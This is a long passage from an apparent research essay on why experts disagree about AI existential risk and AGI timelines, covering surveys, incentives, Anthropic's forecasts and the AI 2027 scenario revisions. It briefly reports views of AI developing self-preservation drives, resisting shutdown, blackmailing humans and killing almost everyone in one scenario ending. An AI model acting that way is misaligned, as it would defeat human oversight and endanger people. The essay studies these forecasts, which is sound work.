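In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Their beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that humans could always switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation.

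Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. But 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many who thought the risks were overstated still took them seriously. There were at most about ten safety researchers, and most had come through the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

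Field also found that the least worried people knew the fewest AI safety concepts, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The relationship was weak. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Knowing this term correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. In the detailed results, 37% of respondents knew at least a little about the term and 21% knew it at least fairly well, although Field writes that only 21% had heard of it.

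Learning the concepts may make people worry, or worried people may read more. The vocabulary also comes largely from the AI safety community, so knowing it partly reflects contact with that community. A sceptic could attribute concern to a lack of knowledge, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This is evidence against the idea that one good essay changes experts' minds, but only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and they read for less than five minutes. Years of one-sided reading could still have a large effect on a student.

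### Protecting an identity

One possible cause of group disagreement is that people assess facts in ways that protect their standing in the groups that matter to them. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, calls this *identity-protective cognition*. It can serve the individual well. For example, one voter's opinion about gun control hardly affects the law, but that voter can lose friends by holding the wrong opinion.

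In Kahan's main experiment, people read a table of results from a made-up study. Suppose crime fell in 200 of 300 cities with a gun ban and in 80 of 100 cities without one. The share that improved is lower with the ban (67% against 80%), so the table counts against the ban, even though more cities with it improved. People who were good with numbers usually did better at such problems, but Kahan and his colleagues found that this advantage disappeared when the right answer conflicted with their politics. The most numerate people were therefore the most politically divided, as if they were using their skill to defend their side.

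That result has mostly failed to replicate. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) list one independent successful replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. One of the six failures is *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), a study of 746 western Europeans' views on immigration. Connor and colleagues said they had reproduced the effect but had not found greater polarisation among highly numerate people.

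A guest post on the blog of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether an early failed replication was convincing. Kahan argued that small samples of whoever was available couldn't represent typical Americans. To address this, Stagnaro and colleagues tested a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original study, on five political issues. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to give the right answer when it suited their politics. Numeracy helped equally whether or not the answer suited them.

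If the surviving result carries over to AI, belonging to a camp would modestly bias how people read new evidence. The experiments give no good reason to think that the smartest members of a camp are the most biased. Professionals could be more or less biased than survey respondents. Their jobs and friendships may depend on holding a particular view about AI, but their research or advice may affect what happens, which gives them more reason to be right.

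The head of PauseAI US has suggested that political identity raises some risk estimates. In this account, libertarians in AI safety dislike regulation so much that they need to believe doom is nearly certain to justify it. Another member of the community disputed this, saying that people in AI safety often call even a 1–10% risk enough to justify serious action, and that they had searched briefly and found no one making the libertarian argument.

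### What sceptics have at stake

Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need help from symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and logic. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) made him an obvious target for criticism whenever AI improves. He has a newsletter and a public reputation built on this position, so he could lose readers and please his opponents if he suddenly changed his mind.

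In 2026 METR published a graph showing that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had a 50% success rate on software tasks that would take a person about 16 hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus conceded that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was a real advance and that Mythos was "awfully good at coding". But he pointed out that a system that succeeds half the time isn't reliable and that software is only part of intelligence. He added that his 2022 essay had been about the limits of simply making models bigger, and that much of the recent progress probably came from symbolic tools such as code interpreters, which he counted as a vindication.

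Some of these answers are stronger than others. Anyone can check the points about reliability and software against what METR measured, and can read the 2022 essay to see whether it was only about scale. The claim of vindication is harder to assess, because almost every leading AI system now combines a neural network with software tools, and Marcus could credit the tools for nearly any advance. Testing his view would require measuring how much of the improvement remains without the tools. He did make one prediction that could count against him. He expected Mythos to score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that AI can do.

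Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, have a different kind of stake. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people could keep control of it without drastic measures. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called that paper the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and planned a book, so they would now have a lot to lose by abandoning the phrase.

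Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to attach probabilities to their view, though they described it as the median outcome and offered predictions that could test it. Without probabilities, readers can't easily tell how much a surprise should change their minds. But Narayanan and Kapoor didn't just take credit for bad news about AI. When some readers came round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing, they warned that these readers might have misunderstood it, since the argument was about how slowly society adopts technology.

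Sceptics can face group pressure too. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left, as a movement, has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right. If so, a left-wing academic who starts to expect AGI soon may worry about sounding like a technology executive. This is one outlet's reading of a broad movement, and nobody appears to have measured such pressure as Clarke measured deference.

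### More than two camps

The familiar picture of two hostile camps came partly from a dispute in March 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. Researchers who studied AI's existing harms objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, thought the two sides differed in their values and academic backgrounds as well as in how likely they considered uncontrollable AI. Someone could take extinction seriously while giving priority to discrimination that AI causes now.

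Bristow and colleagues warned about *sorting*, in which opinions on separate questions align until each person fits one group or the other. Sorted groups have fewer "surprising validators", people whose agreement is persuasive because listeners expected them to disagree. A sceptic who says that an AI result is impressive can persuade other sceptics in a way that an enthusiast can't. A p(doom) encourages sorting because it places everyone on a single scale.

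Other writers have proposed maps that allow for more positions. *VET* (Morris, 2026) describes four common narratives, called Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy, and compares them by valence, effectiveness and trajectory (roughly, whether AI is good or bad, how well it works and where it is heading). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation, clinical trials and organisations that are slow to change.

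This chart groups people differently than p(doom) does. Many AI company heads and some of the industry's strongest critics are in the same corner because both expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. People who want to protect existing institutions and professions from disruption are in the opposite corner. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves where both concerns are high, and they blame polarisation partly on how few others have worked in that area.

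The essay is useful because two people with the same p(doom) can disagree completely about how fast society will change. But it also announces a new research organisation, whose founders drew the chart and put themselves in its most attractive corner. People placed in the other corners may not recognise themselves there. Zvi's pills have a similar weakness. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) is a better sign that the camps can understand each other. It sets out shared positions, including support for independent audits and for transparency from AI developers.

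### Can a group keep itself alarmed?

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from mid-2025, argues that group psychology partly sustains the AI safety community's alarm. Its author, who joined the wider rationalist community in 2011, compares talk of AI danger to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever. The author suggests that some people carry distress from early childhood and experience it as a sense that the world is in terrible danger. When such people meet, they confirm each other's fear but don't relieve it, so they express it more strongly the next time.

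The author also thinks the community has spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action, which exhausts them and can make them excuse bad behaviour. He or she proposes that members agree in advance to stop and reconsider if January 2028 feels "basically like" 2025. The author accepts that the danger may be real, and that the trauma explanation may be wrong and would be hard to disprove.

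The first reply objected to the date. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032–2037 was the most likely period, and even the *AI 2027* team gave 2029 a higher probability than 2027. The commenter estimated that roughly 80% of registered predictions were consistent with nothing terrible having happened by 2028, but agreed that the community needed more faith in humanity and a clearer idea of a good future.

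A simple calculation supports this objection. Suppose a reader thinks the alarm is equally likely to come mainly from group psychology or mainly from evidence. If the chance of a calm 2028 is 95% in the first case and 80% in the second, a calm 2028 should raise the reader's belief in the psychological explanation from 50% to only about 54%. The test may also not apply, because AI has advanced so far since mid-2025 that 2028 is unlikely to feel the same.

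There is some first-hand evidence that fear can raise an estimate. The head of PauseAI US wrote that their probability for the worst outcomes had risen from 20–40% in 2023 to about 60%, partly because of advances in AI and political events, but mainly because they had felt scared and powerless every day. Few people are so candid about their estimates, and one account isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

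Researchers could test whether a group's mood affects estimates by asking the same people for a p(doom) before a gathering, just after it and a month later, and recording which new arguments they had heard. If estimates rose at the gathering without new arguments and then fell back, the group's mood would be the likely cause. The same study would work for sceptics, who may reassure one another after each new advance just as worried people alarm one another. It would show how being together affects each group's estimates, but not which group is closer to the truth, since either frightened or calm people can be right about the size of a danger.

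## How funders, employers and AI companies affect what is stated

Some of the groups that influence people's estimates also pay those people. Employers, investors and donors decide who gets to work on AI full-time, and their choices can bias the estimates the public hears even if nobody lies. The evidence is mostly arguments by people about organisations they worked for, took money from or criticised, plus a few company documents. Nobody seems to have tested the effect on AI forecasters experimentally.

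### How honest estimates can mislead

Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040, and ten founders ask an investor for money to build it. Each gives an honest estimate of the date, and their errors are independent and typically five years in either direction. If the investor backs the founder with the earliest date, that date will on average be about 2032, because the earliest of ten such estimates falls on average about 1.5 standard deviations before the true date. A magazine that always quoted the latest of the ten dates would mislead its readers by as much in the other direction.

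Hiring can have the same effect. A company whose strategy makes sense only if AGI is near will appeal to people who think it is near, while a researcher who expects it in 2060 will probably apply elsewhere. People may also keep quiet about opinions that could lose them a job. One LessWrong commenter gave the example of a student who hopes to become a government policy analyst and hides an unpopular view, but can't admit to hiding anything because that could do the same damage.

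Secrecy makes these biases harder to correct. Someone who expects AGI soon may have a good reason not to explain why, because the explanation could help a rival build it. But then outsiders can't check the reasoning and have to decide whether to trust the person.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, began her 2019 LessWrong essay *The AI Timelines Scam* by arguing that people who ask for large sums have to argue that their projects are worth the money, and that an AI project is worth more if AI is possible soon. Her example was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union put €1.3 billion into the Human Brain Project, which he founded, but nobody had simulated a whole human brain by then.

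Taylor next compared talk of an AI race to the "missile gap", the false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in missiles, which helped justify building more American ones. In the AI version, people argue that they must build AGI first because others won't make it safe, and that they must discuss strategy in private so that others don't get ideas. She thought these claims had little evidence behind them, and the privacy made them hard to challenge.

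Taylor then looked at how AI researchers treated critics. In 2018 Gary Marcus publicised remarks by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, that seemed to agree with Marcus's old criticisms of the method. Some researchers replied that everyone already knew about deep learning's weaknesses, that Marcus had no solution, or that he should criticise the field from within rather than through the press. Taylor pointed out that if critics must propose a better way to build AGI, every acceptable criticism will include a new reason to expect AGI soon.

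She concluded that these pressures made timelines too short, and that people were being "duped into believing a lie". To show how widespread the belief was, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. But she didn't try to refute the technical arguments for short timelines, and said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found them convincing. Her argument gives reasons why people might believe in short timelines even if those timelines were wrong, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

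Scott Alexander objected to the word "scam", arguing that someone who honestly reports a conclusion reached through unconscious bias isn't committing fraud. Taylor answered that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not the person running it knows it is one. Her answer supports her account of the effects, but most readers will still take "scam" as an accusation of deliberate deceit.

Alexander also said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, so profit couldn't easily explain their views. Another reader replied that universities and think tanks sell advice, and also benefit when people believe a new technology is dangerous. Alexander complained more broadly that he could imagine an equally convincing essay about bias towards *long* timelines.

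Other readers described pressures towards later dates. Many AI researchers remembered the "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew, and worried that hype would cause another. They considered late dates more respectable, and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun were saying publicly that AGI was far away. Some of Marcus's critics agreed. Taylor replied that she was describing the effect of the rules for criticism, whatever dates the critics believed. But a list of pressures in one direction can't establish the overall bias without an estimate of how strong the opposite pressures are.

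Events since 2019 have counted against the essay's suggestion that short timelines came mainly from incentives. One reader who had been sceptical wrote six years later that, whatever their motives, AI's boosters had been right that people underrated it. The executives' ten-year forecast runs until 2029, so it may still prove correct.

Rapid progress doesn't show that incentives had no effect, however, because a biased forecaster can also be right. A better test would compare people with the same evidence but different employers. Laster and colleagues did something close to this with economists, but nobody has comparable data on AI forecasters. In Todd's comparison, company leaders still made more accurate forecasts than superforecasters, who had much less to gain from predicting a near date. Any commercial bias was therefore smaller than the superforecasters' errors.

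### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

In December 2025 Yudkowsky made nearly the opposite accusation against the funder Open Philanthropy. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), he argued that the organisation and its effective altruist allies in Oxford had overestimated AI timelines and underestimated the risks. He thought these beliefs had controlled grants and crowded out better ones. His main examples were Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which gave a median timeline of 30 years, and a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly these views.

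He asked insiders to correct him, but said evidence of lively internal debate wouldn't change his mind. He wanted to know whether people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT, or whether Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He described the staff as earnest people who failed to see how hard it is to keep one's timelines free of "what plays well with our funders and friends". This resembles the bias Taylor described, but with the error in the other direction.

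Someone who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy replied to Yudkowsky on LessWrong. They agreed that "30 years" and "10%" were fair summaries of Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020, but doubted that those numbers had much effect on technical grants. Funders usually give extra weight to early dates because their money can do more good if those dates turn out to be right.

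Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within 15 years and that a grant would do five times as much good if that happens. AGI within 15 years contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of expected benefit, and all later dates contribute 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. More than half the expected benefit comes from an outcome the funder considers unlikely, so the funder could sensibly give most of its money to projects that assume AGI is near.

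Open Philanthropy had given similar reasoning in 2016, when Holden Karnofsky wrote that he gave powerful AI more than a 10% chance of arriving before 2036 and that the subject would otherwise have been a lower priority. Another commenter thought that most of the organisation's AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than those Yudkowsky named. Both points weaken the charge about grants. Yudkowsky replied that researchers who hear "we mostly think this is many years out" will still write papers to suit that view.

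The charge that the long estimate influenced careers is harder to dismiss. A student choosing a degree may plan around the median, and Clarke's survey found that people often deferred to Cotra. The former grantee acknowledged this deference but attributed it more to Open Philanthropy's reputation for good thinking than to its money. They added that one staff member had refused to share an opinion so that grantees wouldn't adopt it. Staff were evidently aware of the danger, but this doesn't show how well they avoided it.

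Yudkowsky also cited a contest in which Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. In later comments on LessWrong, he said that all the money had gone to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. When Open Philanthropy announced the winners, it said that other judges could reasonably have chosen differently and that the winning entries didn't represent its settled preferences about research. Neither point explains why the winners favored longer timelines or lower risk, if they did.

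He suggested that similar signals from the funder might explain why superforecasters had underestimated AI. A commenter pointed out that the superforecasters' estimates were much lower than Open Philanthropy's. Cotra's report predicted in 2020 that a company would spend $1 billion training a single AI model by 2025. Two years later, superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the record to reach only $100 million by 2030. Forecasters who wanted to agree with the funder would have given higher numbers. Yudkowsky answered that the funder might have rewarded people for disagreeing with it if they predicted later dates. If so, either agreement or disagreement could be a sign of its influence, which makes the theory very hard to test.

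The evidence against the charge about Oxford was stronger. In 2017, the philosopher Toby Ord asked eight people at the university's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their AGI timelines without seeing one another's answers. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, only 17 years away at the time. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, said that his own views on timelines in 2017 had been wrong but that nobody should treat them as typical of Oxford.

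Secrecy may have made the public record look more sceptical of short timelines than people were in private. One commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously. They didn't want to say so openly because they thought it would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. Taylor had worried about a different effect of secrecy, that it protected short timelines from criticism.

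It is also too early to say how wrong Cotra's estimate was. The economics researcher Matthew Barnett noted that she was forecasting AI that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast, or 20–30% a year. His own median date for that was about 2045. Another commenter compared her date with hints that Yudkowsky had given, including a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 2030. The commenter estimated that Yudkowsky will have been closer than Cotra if AI able to replace humanity arrives before 2037. Yudkowsky hadn't presented the bet as a serious forecast, and replied that "I don't know" is better than a detailed wrong answer.

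The same commenter argued that people can predict dates that are too early as well as too late, and that anyone who blames Cotra for a late date should also credit her if very early dates turn out to be wrong. Their first example of an early date was Anthropic's.

### Anthropic's official forecast

Anthropic has been unusual among AI companies in giving an official date for extremely capable AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined it in autumn 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He found that the company's confidence varied with the document:

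| Where | When "powerful AI" would arrive |
|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | Could be as early as 2026, or could take much longer |
| Anthropic's recommendations to the White House, March 2025 | Could be as soon as late 2026 or 2027; will be before the administration ends in January 2029 |
| Anthropic's web post about those recommendations | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 |

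The web post attributed its prediction to an essay in which Amodei had been much more cautious. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still roughly held to the prediction. Since nobody had given a probability, Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%, while his own estimate was about 6%.

Amodei had described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone for weeks. In his description, a company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt turned this description into abilities that people could check. Powerful AI should be able to carry out AI research with almost no human help, do nearly all the remote work at any one company in most scientific fields, and do the great majority of remote office jobs. He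 would count the prediction as false if AI clearly can't do these things by the start of July 2027.

Powerful AI arriving on time would be stronger evidence for Anthropic's forecast than its failure to arrive would be against it. If Anthropic meant a 50% chance and Greenblatt 6%, an on-time arrival would multiply the odds in favour of Anthropic's view by about eight (50/6), while a miss would cut them by a little under half (50/94). Greenblatt therefore wanted intermediate predictions, but Anthropic had made few. Amodei had said in early 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt thought this hadn't happened, though he found the case complicated and considered lines of code a poor measure of usefulness.

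So he wrote a schedule himself. He took the one in *AI 2027*, compressed it to about 60% of its length, and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027:

| Date | How much faster research engineers work | What AI can usually do at the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Engineering tasks that take a person 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
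| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Virtually all AI research and development |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look more like the March row, mainly because of METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That trend implied a length of about 16 hours by the end of 2026. He also thought that much work would remain after engineering was automated. Even if engineers worked ten times as fast, AI progress might speed up by only about 70%, because research also depends on other things.

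In early December 2026 the forecast is still unresolved. Claude Mythos reached METR's 16-hour level earlier in the year. Greenblatt halved METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's own engineering tasks, so 16 hours becomes eight, about a working day. AI therefore reached the level he expected for December ahead of time. In a November report that Anthropic partly redacted, METR also estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

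AI has met part of Amodei's description of powerful AI by proving famous unsolved theorems. But no public evidence shows that it can do virtually all of Anthropic's research engineering, as the schedule requires by now. Progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected, yet powerful AI by early 2027 would require a very large advance within months. If it doesn't arrive by then, Anthropic should say that its prediction failed, and Greenblatt should still explain what he underestimated.

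### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic went public in November 2026, which gave it new legal reasons to be careful about predictions. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had filed a confidential draft for the offering, it cited Rule 135, which allows a company to publish only a short list of facts about a planned share sale. Other US rules let a company preparing to list keep publishing ordinary factual information for its customers, but that protection doesn't cover forecasts.

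Listed companies may publish forecasts, and many do. A 1995 law gives them some protection from shareholder lawsuits when a forecast proves wrong, especially if they included specific warnings. The law doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering. Anthropic can still give a date for powerful AI, but it now has more to lose if investors can show that executives didn't believe the date or left out important facts about its basis.

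Securities law encourages companies to say what "could" happen without saying how likely it is. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic told investors in October that near-future models could substantially automate AI development. The filing also mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Anthropic had already used "could" in its recommendations to the White House more than a year before the listing, so securities law can't be the only reason for such wording.

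Readers of Anthropic's IPO filing disagreed about whether it exaggerated the danger or played it down. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* emphasised how much of the 335-page document concerned possible harm, but also quoted a finance professor who said that long lists of risks are common. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as normal as possible. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a long list of warnings protects a company from lawsuits but doesn't show how worried the company is or what its p(doom) is.

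The listing also gives more people a financial interest in a near date. Zvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors who accept this will want to hear that the plan will succeed soon. They can't force the company to say so, because the founders control 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, but they can sell their shares if a later date disappoints them.

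## The AI 2027 forecasts: how they were read and revised

The AI Futures Project has kept an unusually full public record of its AGI dates and its reasons for changing them. This makes its scenario *AI 2027* the best-documented case of how people respond when a well-known group names a year for very capable AI and then revises its estimates. Evidence about the case comes from the authors' dated statements, critics' posts and press reports, but most of the evidence on whether a missed date harms credibility comes from research on weather warnings.

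### A year in the title

Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published the AI 2027 scenario on 3 April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all its programming in early 2027 and has a superintelligence by December. In one ending, the race with China continues and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to be safe. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they included two endings partly because they feared a single story would make them look more certain than they were.

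When work on AI 2027 began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, and "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

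The authors did disclose this on the scenario's front page. A LessWrong discussion, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, quotes the original first footnote, where they wrote that their median was somewhat later than the story, which showed roughly their mode. The footnote apparently didn't give Kokotajlo's own median.

The team chose the title "AI 2027" after a survey. Kokotajlo preferred "What 2027 Looks Like" because his 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like" had held up well. He later decided that only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than "AI 2027". The web address proposed for that option also contained the year.

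Almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks. Lifland told AXRP that the name had helped draw more attention to the date than the team expected. He was glad that many readers concluded AGI could come soon, but some fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed that the title was based on a mode rather than the team's median.

### Two records of changing medians

The AI Futures Project has published the history of both men's median dates for AGI:

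| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 from December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
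| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's early entries don't all refer to the same milestone. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. The medians of 2070 and 2050 are later guesses based on those percentages. His November 2020 estimate was for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change the outcome. The apparent 20-year drop during 2020 may therefore partly reflect the change of milestone.

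Kokotajlo's median reached 2027 after he joined OpenAI. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long projects, and that companies had done little to train it for those. He thought a few tenfold increases in such training might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark whose trend suggested that AI would still be below the top score after 2027. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic, and to the end of 2029 that August after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. In November he wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario.

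Lifland often revised his forecasts because of particular results. In 2022 he cut ten years from his median because AI had done much better than he expected on a mathematics benchmark and a general knowledge benchmark. In late 2024 an early version of the group's own model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI also scored higher than he expected on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. By April 2025 the model had two versions, which gave dates of 2027 and 2028 for the "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms a company's human programmers. Lifland chose 2030 for this milestone because the model might be wrong, then added a year to get from coding to AGI.

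In January 2026 he adjusted a newer model's forecast in the other direction. He moved AGI about a year and a half earlier because the model left out AI's effects on hardware research and on automation in the wider economy.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind the scenario's dates. The model used METR's trend in AI's "time horizon", the length of task AI can complete, to estimate when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the horizon would grow exponentially, before counting any help from AI in research, and a 45% chance that it would grow "superexponentially", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

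titotal's main objection was to the superexponential curve. The horizon started at 15 minutes and the first doubling took 4.5 months, so the next would take 4.05 months, then about 3.6, and so on. Even infinitely many of these doublings add up to only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, wherever it starts. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the likeliest date for a superhuman coder, although its median was 2035.

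Lifland thinks an infinite horizon makes sense because he expects AI eventually to beat the best people at tasks of any length, and no finite horizon would describe that ability. He also thinks that going from a one-minute task to a five-minute one takes far more new skills than going from a 100-year project to a 500-year one. titotal doubted this, partly because AI learns from examples, and far more examples and tutorials exist for short tasks than for long ones.

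titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and both matched the past data about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon, while the other reached a horizon of a few months.

titotal also found that the write-up gave a misleading impression of how the model worked. It described fitting a curve to AI's scores on RE-Bench, but the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of when AI would master those tasks. A graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as the scenario's prediction didn't come from the model at all. titotal didn't mind people making rough models, but objected to presenting them as rigorous research when readers were basing life decisions on them.

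Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They apologised for the graph, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, and agreed to explain that even the "exponential" version sped up once AI began helping with research. They also accepted that they should have explained how they adjusted the RE-Bench dates. But they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They argued that many important factors had no data, so any complete forecast would need intuitive estimates, and that publishing a flawed model at least let others criticise the reasoning. They asked which model titotal would use instead, but titotal had declined to offer one and had recommended plans that would work across a wide range of dates.

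titotal showed that the forecast depended heavily on judgement, which matters because the charts and code made it look more like a measurement. This doesn't show that the judgement was bad, and a forecaster who picked one of titotal's slower curves would also be relying on judgement. One LessWrong reader concluded that the model mostly recorded the authors' intuitions, which deserved some weight but much less than a simple extrapolation of a trend. Another thought its proper use was to check that the story didn't clash with what people already knew.

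The critique affected the forecasts. The authors first replied that it wouldn't change their overall median much, then edited the reply to say that it might. A month later, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model and partly because of evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. He told AXRP that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems before titotal did.

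Lifland moved further from titotal's view of the curve's shape and later put about a 90% probability on some kind of acceleration, though he allowed for a wide range of strengths. But by August 2026, he and his co-authors listed disagreement over this acceleration among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, because it could lead to vastly different dates.

### A "delayed" doomsday

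At the end of 2025 the group released a new model with later dates, and in early January newspapers reported the change as a delay to the end of humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Technology sites repeated the news within days. The headline of TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) presented his forecast as a deadline, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "leading AI doomsayer".

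Inc published the least accurate version, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026). It said Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would end in April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034. But people die in only one of the scenario's two endings, and that happens in 2030. Nobody on the team had confidently predicted that AGI would arrive in 2027.

The AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors in the coverage. Several outlets had exaggerated the authors' confidence and compared an old mode with a new median, or with the result the new model gave when every setting was at its median. Some had also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo. The site used Lifland's settings by default, as stated in a note beside the graphs, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo.

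Comparing each forecaster's median with his own earlier median gives a much smaller delay than the one in Inc:

| What is compared | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year in the title, and the date for superintelligence in Inc's article | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's AGI medians, April 2025 and January 2026 | 2028 | End of 2030 | About 2.5 years |
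| Lifland's AGI medians, April 2025 and January 2026 | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

Setting every input to a model at its median can also give a result far from the model's median result. Suppose AGI requires two steps, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each step is two years, so the median settings give a total of four. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, and their median is ten. This example is deliberately lopsided, but forecasts with long right tails behave similarly.

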